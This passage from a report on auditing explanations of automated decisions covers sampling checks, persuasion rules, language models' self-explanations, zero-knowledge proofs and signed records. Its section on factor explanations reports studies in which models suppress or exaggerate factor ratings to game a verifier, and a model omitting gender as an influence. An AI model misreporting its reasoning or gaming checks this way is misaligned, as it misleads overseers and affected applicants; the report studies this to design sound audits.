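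She can do better if she knows which letters to check. Suppose the bank cherry-picks only in letters to one group, which makes up a fifth of its applicants. An overall rate of 8% then means a rate of 40% within the group, and six checks there give her a 95% chance of finding a breach. Targeting the checks is therefore worthwhile, but using the letters' contents to target them is risky because the bank writes the letters.

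### Checks that reward silence

When the budget is small, checking the claims that look most important can backfire. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens with factor explanations, in which a language model rates how much each part of a question, or factor, influenced its answer. Each rating is a number p between 0 and 1. To check a factor, a verifier replaces it n times and calculates D, the share of replacements that change the answer. The model loses (p − D)² points for each factor checked.

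This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the truth gives the best expected score. If Δ is the factor's true influence, the expected loss from a check is

(p − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/n.

The second term is noise from the small number of replacements, and the model can't affect it. As long as the verifier's choice of factors doesn't depend on the model's report, the model does best by reporting p = Δ.

Now suppose the verifier checks factors in proportion to their reported importance. An honest model loses 0.083 points on average each time the verifier uses three replacements to check a factor that changes the answer half the time. A model that reports zero for this factor avoids the check, and a model that reports zero for every factor loses no points, which is the best possible score. Adding a bonus for each important factor that the verifier confirms creates the opposite problem, because the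 model can then gain points by exaggerating the importance of factors that had no influence.

Zhang and colleagues measured influences for five language models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families on four benchmarks covering social bias, arithmetic, reading across several paragraphs, and yes/no questions with listed evidence. They then computed what a simulated agent would report if its only objective were to maximize its score.

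| How the verifier chooses factors | Reported truthfully | Suppressed | Exaggerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the report | 63.1% | 36.9% | 0% |
| In proportion to the report, with a bonus | 36.5% | 0.4% | 63.1% |
| Regardless of the report | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The first row is probably worse than it looks, because the agent seems to have suppressed every factor that mattered. The 63.1% seem to be the factors that had no influence, whose true value is zero, since the same share turned into exaggerations once there was a bonus.

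The verifier can still use the report to choose most of its checks. When Zhang and colleagues reserved 10% of the checks for factors chosen regardless of the report, the agent reported about 98% of factors truthfully. Two other proper scoring rules gave the same result, so the improvement comes from how the checks are chosen rather than from the particular scoring rule.

The 10% figure is specific to these benchmarks. The paper derives a formula for the share of explanations that must be checked before honesty beats complete silence, which depends on how noisy the checks are. For a question with five factors, where two change the answer half the time and the other three never change it, the formula gives 45% with three replacements per factor and 8% with thirty.

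A small reserve also catches concealment slowly. If the verifier makes one check per question and spreads a 10% reserve evenly over five factors, a factor reported as zero has a 2% chance of being checked on each question. She needs 149 questions for a 95% chance of testing it at least once. If she made all her checks at random, she would need 14.

The evidence that real language models respond to these incentives is weaker. In one experiment, the five models chose from a menu of possible reports and almost always switched between suppression and honesty when the checking rule changed. But the menu listed each option's expected reward, and the prompt told them to pick the highest. When they had to work out the rewards themselves, they chose the truthful report much less often. In repeated games with feedback, checks that followed the report led to somewhat more suppression. Zhang and colleagues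 treat these results as evidence only of the direction of the effect, and recommend the reserve because future models may be more strategic.

### Contrasts that the provider never offered

The argument does not transfer directly to counterfactuals. It depends on noise, and there is none when a deterministic model either changes its decision or doesn't. An honest provider then loses nothing by being checked. (This is also true of the hiring example that Zhang and colleagues use for illustration, where every factor is either decisive or irrelevant. Honesty and silence tie there, although they describe silence as the agent's best choice.)

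Even without noise, a bank may leave a factor out of its letters because it fears a discrimination complaint. If checks cover only the factors in the letters, they will miss the omission. In one of the bias questions, Helen did badly in the mathematics part of an interview and John did well. A DeepSeek model answered that John was good at maths and rated gender as having no influence, but swapping the genders changed its answer. A verifier who tests only the factors a model cites as reasons would not have tried this swap.

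The counterpart for a counterfactual explanation is a contrast the provider never offered. In the five-candidate loan example, the bank's rule is sparsity, and it tells the woman she needs a permanent job, €1,000 more and another year of age. Testing that statement won't reveal that the bank broke its rule, because the statement is true. The breach can be found only by testing the change the bank left out, to income and gender.

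The auditor can use the rule to work out which changes to try. Under sparsity, a letter that changes three of the four features follows the rule only if changing any one or two of the four would not be enough. That gives her ten claims to test, four about single features and six about pairs, and one of them is false. If she tests one of the ten at random, using an exact search over the values of the features involved, she finds the breach 10% of the time.

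If every letter is of this kind and 8% contain such a breach, testing one random claim per letter takes 373 tests for a 95% chance of finding one. Testing all ten claims in 36 letters takes 360, so spreading the tests over more letters saves nothing. Deciding in advance which omissions matter does save work. Four of the ten claims involve gender, and testing those four in 36 letters takes 144 tests. If she tested only those, she would miss a bank that was hiding something else, so she should keep some tests for claims drawn at random. Her list comes from the rule and her own priorities, so the bank can't shorten it by leaving gender out of the letter.

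*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. Its method makes two versions of an input, one that strengthens a concept and one that weakens it, and tests whether the model's decisions differ significantly. It then looks for concepts that affect the decision but are not cited as a justification in the model's reasoning. A concept still counts as cited if the reasoning mentions it only to dismiss it. Testing every concept on every input would be infeasible, so the method drops unpromising concepts early.

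### Committing in advance to what will persuade

The auditor has to decide both what to check and what a successful check should convince her of. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, analyse a listener who can verify one of two facts and announces beforehand what she will check and what will persuade her. The speaker knows both facts and wants the listener to say yes whatever they are. The listener can punish a lie only by saying no.

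Glazer and Rubinstein give the example of a job applicant with two former employers, where the new employer has time to interview only one of them. Suppose performance in each job is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the new employer wants to hire him if the two add up to at least 1. If she ignores what the applicant says and requires at least 0.5 in the first job, she makes the wrong decision 25% of the time. Letting him choose which job she checks doesn't help if she keeps the threshold at 0.5, because he will choose the better one. If she raises the threshold to two thirds, her error rate falls to about 17%, and Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no other rule can do better.

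The proof uses the L-principle. Suppose the employer wants only applicants who did well in both jobs, and compare three people: one who did well in both, one who did well only in the first, and one who did well only in the second. Either of the last two can falsely claim to have done well in both. When the employer hears that claim, she either turns down the honest applicant or relies on at most one fact, which one of the two liars can also show. However she chooses what to check, the probabilities of a mistake about these three people therefore add up to at least one.

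Random checks help when neither fact is very informative alone. In another example, a judge should release a suspect only if two witnesses contradict each other, but can question only one of them. With ten equally likely versions of events, always releasing the suspect is wrong 10% of the time, and the best rule without randomness is wrong 9% of the time. The judge can lower this to 5% by making the suspect's lawyer state what both witnesses said, questioning one at random, and releasing the suspect if the lawyer's account of that witness was correct. If the witnesses agree, the lawyer has to lie about one of them without knowing which one the judge will question.

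Randomness matters here because the listener picks the evidence. *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006) shows that when the speaker picks the evidence, some fixed rule is always at least as good as any random one. That rule can look arbitrary. Suppose a listener should agree if at least three of five facts favour the speaker, who can show only two. Accepting any two favourable facts leads to mistakes in 10 of the 32 possible cases. Accepting two favourable facts only if they are next to each other in the list, such as the second and third, reduces this to 5. Fishman and Hagerty's arbitrary order makes disclosure more informative in much the same way.

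The lawyer's position is the useful one to copy in an audit of explanations. Before the auditor draws her sample, the bank could file its whole ranked list of candidate explanations for every applicant, or a statement of whether changing each set of features would have reversed the decision. To conceal anything, the bank would then have to make a specific false claim, and the auditor could test a few claims at random. Unlike the judge and the employer, a regulator can also impose fines. If the auditor checks one letter in a hundred and a check always reveals cherry-picking, any fine larger than a hundred times the bank's gain from a letter makes cherry-picking unprofitable.

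The announced rule is also credible, even if nothing binds the listener to it. In the 2004 paper, the speaker has a best strategy that gives the listener no reason to depart from the rule later.

### Language models that write their own counterfactuals

A language model can decide a case and then write the counterfactual itself. A prompt replaces the selection rule, but the model may not follow it. Anyone who can query the model can easily test the counterfactual by submitting the edited input in a new conversation and checking whether the answer changes. *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (Kong, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) includes this test in its evaluation. GPT-4o labels network traffic as normal or critical, then responds to a second prompt with one edit meant to reverse the label. The researchers run the edited traffic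 through the classifier again.

It is harder to check whether the edit is the smallest one. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used tasks small enough that they could get each model's prediction for every possible combination of feature values. Seven models predicted incomes, house prices and heart disease from two to four features, with between 1,600 and 1,936 combinations per task. The researchers therefore knew the closest counterfactual for each case. They then asked the models for counterfactuals using two prompts, and in one of them they required the smallest change and defined how to measure it.

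| | Ordinary prompt | Prompt for the smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals that change the model's answer, range over models and tasks | 78–100% | 10–67% |
| Counterfactuals that are exactly the closest, average | 2.9% | 14.9% |
| Average overshoot of o3's valid answers (income, houses, heart disease) | 16%, 42%, 50% | 2%, 1%, 2% |

Overshoot is how far an answer goes beyond the closest counterfactual, as a share of the largest distance possible in the task. With the ordinary prompt, the models' answers were mostly true but useless. When OpenAI's o3 was asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it named the largest house in the data 46% of the time, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. With the stricter prompt, the models usually changed too little, so their answers were false.

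An auditor who tests only whether the answer changes would therefore favour the ordinary prompt, and a provider could pass nearly every check with explanations that are almost uninformative, so she has to score closeness as well. If three quarters of the counterfactuals fail under the stricter prompt, two random checks will almost certainly find a failure, but she would learn nothing about selection from it, because an honest provider fails just as often. If the provider reruns the model until a counterfactual works, she also needs a log of the attempts.

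Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of the failures. The reasoning models, at least, could handle the distance measure, picking the closest of four points 98% to 100% of the time. Unstable predictions were not the problem either. For Llama 3.3 70B on the income task, 91% of the failed counterfactuals still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. But in 30 reasoning traces from a DeepSeek model, the model never tried to predict its own answer, and often wrote as if it were explaining some other system. Telling it to predict its own answer raised its success rate on house prices only from 21% to 23%.

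These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages describe an earlier generation. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) also found that models' predictions often disagreed with their own counterfactuals. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models on film reviews and on whether one sentence follows from another. The share of edits that changed the model's own answer ranged from 3% for a model with one billion parameters to 96.5% for one with eight billion, and rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of size. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear link with general ability, but their smallest model had 27 billion parameters, and most of the improvement in the newer study came below that size. Nobody can list every possible film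 review, so the newer study measures how close an edit stays to the original but not whether a closer edit would also change the answer.

The newer study also shows that a prompt can improve how an explanation looks. When the model first listed the words behind its answer and then edited only those, its edits were smaller and agreed better with the words that human annotators had marked. But these edits changed the model's answer more often than those from the plain prompt in only 11 of 20 settings. They changed it less often in the other nine, including all six settings with the three largest Qwen models.

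An auditor can also ignore the model's account and run experiments. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates this with an agent that looks for surprising behaviour, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour recurs. Google's Gemma 3, for instance, misstated the range of a random number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

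They also trained models to predict whether such an edit would change their own behaviour. The training worked on new kinds of prompts, and the models predicted almost as well as a stronger outside model that saw only the transcript. But when two models were each trained on data about both, each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. This suggests that the models had no private knowledge of their own workings. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports the more favourable result that a model's trained explanations follow its current behaviour even when the training data describe an earlier version of the model.

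In either case, running the edit is more reliable than asking the model. A full investigation by Karvonen and colleagues' agent costs about one or two dollars, so 36 would cost at most about $72. The agent chooses its edits without relying on the model's stated reasons, which removes the reward for leaving reasons out, but it can still miss a cause it doesn't test.

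## What do cryptographic commitments and proofs add?

A bank that treats its model as a trade secret may be reluctant to give even an auditor access to it. Cryptographic commitments and proofs let the applicant check her letter on her own computer while the bank keeps the model hidden.

### Fixing a rule without revealing it

A commitment resembles a sealed envelope that the bank deposits on a known date. The bank takes a message m, picks a long random number ρ and publishes a short digest of the two:

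com = Commit(m; ρ)

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurer whose model has passed an audit and whose customers want to know that it still uses the same model. The insurer publishes a commitment to the model, which is a digest computed from a message m (here, the model) and a random number ρ. The commitment must be hiding, meaning that the digest reveals nothing about m, and binding, meaning that the insurer can't feasibly find a second message with the same digest. Hiding depends on ρ. If a bank published a digest of the word "sparsity" without a random number, anyone could compute the digests of a few likely rules and see which one matched. To open a commitment, the bank hands over m and ρ, and anyone can recompute the digest.

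In the five-candidate loan example, m would contain the trained model, the metric and its scaling, the tie-breaking rule and the procedure for choosing seeds. If the bank publishes the digest before it accepts any applications, it can't switch from sparsity to distance when sparsity selects e1, the explanation that mentions gender. A message with a different metric, model or tie-breaking rule wouldn't match the digest.

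The commitment doesn't stop the bank from trying many specifications on past applicants before it publishes the digest. A dishonest bank could also publish a hundred digests for different rules and later open whichever suits the case, so a public register would have to allow each lender only one active commitment at a time. The bank needs a new commitment if it updates its model, and each application should fall under the commitment in force when it arrived. Otherwise, the bank could read the application before committing to a rule.

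A digest also doesn't show that the bank followed the rule. The bank can open the commitment to an auditor, who then reruns the procedure and knows when the bank committed to it. The bank needs a proof to convince the applicant without opening the commitment.

### Proving a calculation on a hidden model

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the bank is the prover and the applicant is the verifier. The public statement might be "the model behind this digest refuses this application". The private evidence, called the witness, is the model's weights and the random number ρ. Such a proof has three properties:

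- It is complete, so an honest bank can always convince the applicant.
- It is sound, so a bank with a false statement has only a negligible chance of convincing her.
- It is zero-knowledge, so she learns nothing about the weights beyond what the statement itself reveals.

In many systems, the prover turns every step of the calculation into an equation between whole numbers and encodes all the equations in polynomials. Two different polynomials agree at very few points, so a check at one random point almost always exposes an error. Random masks hide the values the prover has to disclose for the check. The prover does far more work than the verifier. It also has to round the model's weights, because the equations use whole numbers.

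If the bank publishes one digest for everybody and proves each decision against it, all its applicants know that the same model decided their cases. Query audits can't guarantee this, because a provider can answer the auditor with one model and its customers with another.

### How ExpProof proves an explanation

In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) apply cryptographic commitments and proofs to explanations, the first to do so to their knowledge. They are responding to Bordt and colleagues' warning that explanations fail when provider and recipient have opposing interests. Their system proves that explanations were computed correctly, but the explanations come from LIME and are not counterfactuals. LIME samples points around the applicant, gets the model's decision for each, fits a linear model to the results and reports the features with the largest coefficients.

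1. Before any application arrives, the bank commits to the model's weights and to a secret random number r_p. The model's architecture and LIME's settings are public.
2. The applicant sends her data and a random number of her own, r_v. The bank adds the two numbers and uses the sum as the key to a hash function, which generates the sample points around her.
3. The bank proves the model's output for her application and for each sample point, of which there were 300 in the main experiments.
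4. Some versions of LIME give nearby points more weight, using an exponential function of distance. Proof systems handle addition and multiplication well but not exponentials, so the bank proves that each weight matches an entry in a public table of precomputed values. Another table converts evenly spread random numbers into normally distributed ones.
5. The bank proves that its linear model is close to the best possible fit.
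6. It proves that the explanation lists the five largest coefficients.

The second step prevents either side from choosing the samples. The bank fixed r_p before it saw r_v, and the applicant doesn't know r_p, so the sum is random as long as one of them picks a number at random. The same method would work for the seed of a counterfactual search. In the earlier example where 30% of DiCE runs leave gender out, the bank would get a single draw instead of as many as it likes. But if the bank could claim a technical fault and ask for a new number twice, its chance of avoiding gender would rise from 30% to 66%, so each application should have only one number.

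The fifth step avoids a costly calculation. LIME looks for the coefficients w that minimise

l(w) = ‖Xw − y‖² / 2n + α‖w‖₁,

where X holds the n sample points and y the model's outputs. The first term is the error of the fit, and the second is a penalty that keeps the explanation short. Solving this inside a proof would be slow. But the problem has a companion, called its dual, and every permitted solution v of the dual gives a lower bound g(v) on the smallest value that l can take. The bank finds w and v outside the proof, then proves only that the duality gap is small:

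l(w) − g(v) ≤ ε

For example, if l(w) is 0.2504 and g(v) is 0.2498, no coefficients can improve on w by more than 0.0006. The applicant doesn't need to know how the bank found either number.

Yadav and colleagues set the tolerance ε to 0.001 in their experiments. This leaves the bank a little discretion, because two different sets of coefficients can both be within 0.001 of the optimum. A bank could look for a set that moves gender from fifth to sixth place, which drops it from the explanation. Yadav and colleagues bound how far the coefficients can be from the true ones, and they want the customer or a regulator to set ε. Taking that decision away from the bank seems necessary, since the tolerance allows the same kind of choice as an open tie-breaking rule.

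They tested the system on three data sets about credit and income: Adult, German Credit and a set of credit card customers. The models were neural networks with two layers of 16 units and random forests with five or six trees. The table shows average resource use on a server with 64 processors, for the version with normally distributed samples and no distance weights. The "border" version first searches for a nearby point with the opposite decision and explains the model there.

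| Model and version | Time to prove | Time to verify | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, standard LIME | 1.17 minutes | 0.11 seconds | 10.4 KB |
| Neural network, border version | 4.85 minutes | 0.30 seconds | 18.3 KB |
| Random forest, standard LIME | 2.02 minutes | 0.14 seconds | 16.2 KB |
| Random forest, border version | 8.46 minutes | 0.44 seconds | 17.3 KB |

Across all the versions of standard LIME on neural networks, a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to verify, and was at most 13 KB. This is easily fast enough for a bank that has days to send a letter. However, the models are much smaller than the 100-tree forests for which exact solvers can find the closest counterfactual. Larger models mainly increase the time needed to prove the outputs. When Yadav and colleagues timed the parts separately, proving the outputs took 42 seconds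 for a network with two layers and 319 seconds for one with 40, while the times for sampling and fitting hardly changed.

### What a counterfactual version would have to prove

No published system seems to prove counterfactual explanations in zero knowledge. The closest are ExpProof, which covers LIME explanations, and *ZK-Value* (2026), which covers scores for how much each training record is worth. Most of the parts for such a system exist, but what it would have to prove depends on the claims in the letter.

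| Claim in the letter | What the bank has to prove |
|---|---|
| "Our model refused you" | One model output, f(x) |
| "These changes would have reversed the decision" | A second output, f(e), from the same committed model |
| "Our committed search selected this explanation" | The joint seed, every model output that the search used, and the ranking |
| "No better explanation exists" | That the decision stays the same for every input that would rank higher than e |

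The first two claims take little computation to prove, since ExpProof already proves 301 outputs per applicant. But they require some care with rounding. Yadav and colleagues rounded their networks' weights to four decimal places, which reduced accuracy by about 1%. The closest counterfactual lies just across the decision boundary, where a small rounding difference can reverse the result, so the bank should also use the rounded model to make its actual decisions.

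Proving these two claims would stop a bank from inventing a counterfactual or taking it from another model, but not from cherry-picking. All five candidates in the loan example would pass.

A proof of the search goes further, and the border version of ExpProof comes close to providing one. It starts from the applicant's data, takes small steps along a few random directions until the decision changes, and keeps the nearest point where this happens. That point is a counterfactual, though ExpProof uses it only as the point at which to run LIME. A bank could publish the counterfactual with a proof that the committed search produced it.

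The quality would be poor. With 20 continuous features and a flat decision boundary, the nearest such point along five random directions is typically almost four times as far away as the closest counterfactual. A better search needs more model outputs. DiCE's random search, for instance, tries at least 2,000 altered records per applicant, and the proof would have to cover all of them.

The search proof would still prevent the bank from choosing among runs. The bank couldn't discard a result, switch methods or stop early, because the applicant contributed to the seed and the commitment fixes the rest. She would know that a particular procedure produced her counterfactual, but not whether a better one exists.

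### Proving that nothing closer exists

The last claim in the table concerns every possible alternative. If the rule is distance, the bank has to prove that

f(e′) = f(x) for every e′ with d(x, e′) < d(x, e).

This is simple for some models. If the model is linear with weights w and constant b, the features are continuous and distance is measured in a straight line, the boundary lies exactly |w·x + b| / ‖w‖ from the applicant x, so the bank has to prove only one formula. A single decision tree divides applicants into boxes and gives everyone in a box the same decision. The bank then has to show that no accepting box is closer than e, which takes one comparison per box.

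For neural networks, the bank needs a robustness certificate, which guarantees that no change within a given radius alters the decision. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) proves such certificates in zero knowledge. A network with ReLU units divides the input space into regions and is linear within each one. *FairProof*'s algorithm starts in the applicant's region, repeatedly crosses the unexplored wall between regions that is nearest to the applicant, and stops when the nearest wall is the decision boundary. The proof covers only the regions visited. To save computation, the algorithm measures the distance to the infinite plane containing each wall, so the certified radius can be smaller than the true one but never larger.

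FairProof gives sensitive features such as gender a weight of zero in the distance, so a positive radius proves that a change of gender alone would not have reversed the decision. In the loan example, e1 changes gender and raises income by €3,000, which is 0.3 on the rescaled axis, so the certified radius could not exceed 0.3. If the bank sent e3 instead, at a distance of 1.025, the applicant would see from the smaller radius that a smaller change than e3 might have reversed the decision. She couldn't be sure, because the method can understate the radius.

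FairProof took an average of 1.17 minutes per certificate on German Credit, with a proof of 43.5 KB. Its largest networks had hidden layers of only eight and two units, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of units.

*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) handles much larger networks with a system called PANDA. PANDA encloses each unit's curved response between two straight lines, then combines these lines layer by layer into a bound on the output. If the bound shows that "grant" can't overtake "refuse" anywhere within the radius, no counterfactual exists there. The bank searches for good lines outside the proof, and inside it only has to show that they enclose the curve. For the S-shaped functions common in neural networks, this takes checks at up to four points per line, because the gap between line and curve can only reach its minimum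 at the two ends of the interval or the two places where the curve is as steep as the line.

For a network with 2.9 million parameters, PANDA took just under four minutes to produce a proof on one processor core and about ten seconds to verify it. The proof was 17 MB, over a thousand times as large as ExpProof's. A network of the same size with S-shaped activation functions took about five and a half minutes.

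A certificate for a loan application would also have to deal with features that have no intermediate values. These methods treat every number within the radius as possible, including a job halfway between temporary and permanent, and the proof could fail because of a profile that no applicant can have. FairProof shows how to avoid this for sensitive features by making a separate calculation for each combination of their values. Suppose the bank ranks by distance and sends e3, whose squared distance is 1.05. Changing gender or job type uses up 1 of that, so it would have to prove three things:

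- With gender and job unchanged, no changes of income and age with a combined distance below 1.025 reverse the refusal.
- With only gender changed, none with a combined distance below 0.224 do.
- With only the job changed, none with a combined distance below 0.224 do.

If both change, the distance is at least 1.414, so there is nothing to prove. With ten yes/no features and a larger distance, the number of combinations could reach 1,024.

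PANDA measures distance by the largest change in any one feature, so to cover everything within a straight-line distance, the bank would have to certify a box containing that region. With 20 features, the corners of the box are about 4.5 times as far away as its sides, and a counterfactual in a corner would make the proof fail even if it ranked below e. PANDA's bounds also aren't exact, so it can't prove every true claim, and a failed proof doesn't mean that a closer counterfactual exists. This is a bigger problem for proving that a counterfactual is the closest than for an ordinary robustness test, because the certificate has to reach right up to the decision boundary.

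Zhong and colleagues timed a version without the zero-knowledge parts, which they expect to add only a small constant factor. Their guarantees apply to the rounded model. In their experiments, every claim that held before rounding also held afterwards. But their only test on personal data was one case on a tiny network trained on Adult, where coarse rounding changed the bound by 12.6%. They mention a concurrent system, Azkaban, that rules out rounding errors, but its proofs are slower and much larger.

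A bank could make an imperfect certificate useful by reporting both the distance of its explanation and the radius within which it can prove there is no counterfactual. If the explanation is at a distance of 1.0 and the proven radius is 0.8, any closer counterfactual is at most 20% closer. A regulator could set the largest permitted gap, as it could for a solver that runs out of time.

A sparsity rule needs a different certificate. To show that e1 has the fewest changes, the bank would have to prove that no change to a single feature, however large, reverses the refusal. This proof may be harder for income than for gender, because the straight lines fit a curve less tightly over a long interval.

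*Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) presents a joint calculation that certifies robustness in 0.1 to 200 seconds. According to Zhong and colleagues, this method also hides the applicant's data from the bank but assumes that the bank follows the protocol. The method is therefore unsuitable for an applicant who suspects the bank of cheating.

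### Signed records

A bank can make its records hard to alter with far fewer resources. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) proposes a signed packet for every decision. The packet covers the applicant's data, the prediction, the contribution of different causes, the versions of the model and policy, and a counterfactual account of how the decision depends on protected features such as gender. This account would have to address the contrast that the bank in the loan example wants to avoid.

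The bank computes a digest of each packet and combines the digests in groups of 32. It repeats this with the combined digests until one digest, the root, represents the whole batch. Each signed root also includes the previous root, so changing an old packet would change every later root. For 10,000 packets, the tree has three levels. Kareem and Çeliktaş state that an auditor needs about three other digests to check that a packet belongs to the tree. An ordinary tree of this shape requires up to 31 per level, or 93 in total, but that is still only about 3 KB. Kareem and Çeliktaş's prototype produced around 4,120 packets a second.

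If the bank had sent the applicant e3, it could no longer show an auditor a record with e1. Outsiders must be able to see the roots. Otherwise the bank could keep one set of records for the auditor and another for itself. The records don't prove that their contents are correct or complete. A bank could commit omittance by running its search ten times and recording only one result, and the ledger would still be intact. Kareem and Çeliktaş assume an honest issuer and leave proofs of the calculations to future work.

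The researchers' own experiment shows that the results depend heavily on what the institution commits to. Each institution publishes a graph of which features can influence which, and marks the forbidden routes. In simulated loan data with direct discrimination by gender, the researchers found using the correct graph that forbidden routes affected 43% of decisions. When they left out the direct link from gender to the decision, the figure fell to 1.2%, and signing that incorrect graph would have preserved the error.

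### Trusting a chip instead of a proof

Hardware attestation replaces the mathematical proof with trust in a processor's manufacturer. The processor measures the software it loads and signs a report, which an applicant or auditor can compare with the committed program. The program can stay as it is, because nobody has to convert its calculations into equations. A bank could therefore run an exact solver on a forest of 100 trees and give the applicant the closest counterfactual with an attestation that the solver produced it, which none of the zero-knowledge systems above can do.

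noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an overview by an IT company, reports that such attestation is already in use. Google's Private AI Compute, for example, gives a server its credentials only after checking the server's attestation. The overview also notes that NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the protection it offers for its H100 chip. This exclusion is more serious for explanations than for ordinary cloud computing. A cloud customer mainly worries about outsiders and the cloud company, whereas the refused applicant distrusts the bank, which may own the machine. Running the program at an independent data centre would reduce that risk.

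Attestation otherwise has the same limits as a search proof. It can show that the bank ran the committed program once, but the bank might run it again with another seed unless the applicant contributes to the seed.

### Proof costs for larger models

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, February 2026) still described zero-knowledge proofs as infeasible for large language models. The computation required has fallen quickly since then. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves complete answers from GPT-2 at about 174 tokens (words or parts of words) a minute and from Google's Gemma 3 at about 86. Verification takes between 1 and 3.7 seconds. Spreading the work over several machines raised the speed to as much as 1,855 tokens a minute.

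These systems could prove that an edit changes a language model's answer. At 86 tokens a minute with Gemma 3, proving two 300-token answers would take about seven minutes. Proofs can also cover a longer series of steps. In *zkAgent*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) proved a run of a coding assistant in about 100 seconds and verified the proof in 0.28 seconds.

In August 2026, the company Attestable announced much higher speeds. noze cites Attestable's figure of 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B, a 31-billion-parameter model, on a single H100. Verification took less than a second. But Attestable had not named its proof system at the time, so outsiders couldn't assess how hard it would be to forge a proof.

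Proving two outputs is therefore becoming practical even for fairly large models, but proving that no smaller edit would have changed the answer remains harder. PANDA works on simple layered networks with numerical inputs, and a certificate for text would have to cover every shorter edit someone could write.

### Proofs of training

All the proofs so far start from a model that already exists. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues assume the bank trained its model honestly, and acknowledge that a model trained to give biased decisions with harmless explanations would pass every check in ExpProof. They suggest adding a zero-knowledge proof of training, which shows that the committed weights came from running a stated training procedure on committed data.

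In *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, Sharma (2026) measured proof times and sizes for training linear and logistic regression on 23 features of credit card customers. Each training step adjusts the weights to fit a batch of examples. With 256 examples per batch, one step took about 3 seconds to prove and half a second to verify, and its proof was about 80 KB. If times and sizes grow in proportion to the number of steps, 1,000 steps would take 50 minutes to prove and about eight minutes to verify, with 80 MB of proofs. *ZKBoost* (2026) develops proofs of training for XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, which are more typical of lending.

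A proof of training doesn't restrict which data the trainer uses. Sharma adds a check of whether each training record belongs to another party's committed data set, which takes 4.5 milliseconds and 20 KB per record. This lets a bank find out whether someone else trained on its customers' records. The same check could show that a lender used only records from an approved source. But Sharma's protocol uses one commitment for the training proof and another for the membership check, and it doesn't yet enforce that both contain the same data, so a dishonest trainer could commit to different data in each.

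Luck and colleagues show that a provider that controls the training data can engineer it so that the resulting model passes a known audit, without changing the training procedure. One of their models reached over 99% accuracy on the audit data but less than 30% on new cases from the same population. A proof of honest training would not have exposed it, because they had followed the training procedure. Of nine published certification schemes they reviewed, six were at least partly vulnerable to such attacks. They didn't test explanations, but the same reasoning suggests that a proof of training can't rule out a model with misleading explanations unless someone other than the provider controls the data.

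Their remedy is to test on data independent of both the model and its training set. The provider commits to the model first, and the auditor then draws fresh cases. A fairness proof for the whole model could remove the need for a test set. *FairZK* (2025) calculates a bound on unfairness from the model's weights and summary information about its inputs, and proves this bound for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. A bank could publish such a proof alongside its letters, so that applicants would not have to rely on explanations alone to detect discrimination.

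## Does fixing the rule only move the manipulation elsewhere?

Every check so far compares an explanation with a rule already chosen. If the bank writes the rule, it can look for one that seldom produces a letter awkward for the bank, even when applied honestly. It can then publish the rule, commit to it, let auditors rerun it and attach a proof to every letter. This isn't cherry-picking as Hinns and colleagues define it, because every applicant gets the explanation that ranks first. If the objection holds, the constraints could do harm, since applicants may trust a slanted letter more when it comes with a proof.

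The bank still has several choices after it fixes a rule. The objection holds only if those choices let the bank steer thousands of letters about as well as it could steer a single letter.

### Weights, units and encodings

In the five-candidate loan example, two explanations compete for first place under straight-line distance. Candidate e1 changes the applicant's gender and adds €3,000 of income. Candidate e3 gives her a permanent job, €1,000 more and another year of age. Let g be the weight that the rule puts on a change of gender, and p the weight on a change of job type. The squared distances are

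e1: 0.09 + g²

e3: 0.05 + p²

With both weights at 1, e3 has a smaller squared distance than e1 (1.05 versus 1.09), so it is selected and the letter doesn't mention gender. If the bank raises p to 1.03, e3's squared distance rises to 1.111, so e1 is selected and the letter mentions gender again. The order flips at p = √1.04, or about 1.02. A regulator could not use any fact about jobs or gender to decide whether p should be 1 or 1.03.

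The choice of units has the same effect. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, call it "somewhat arbitrary" to scale features by how they are distributed in the training data. Depending on its data, one lender might treat a year on the job as equivalent to $5,000 of income, and another might treat it as equivalent to $10,000. Suppose an applicant could reverse her refusal with either $7,000 more income or one more year in her job. The first lender would tell her to wait a year, and the second to earn more.

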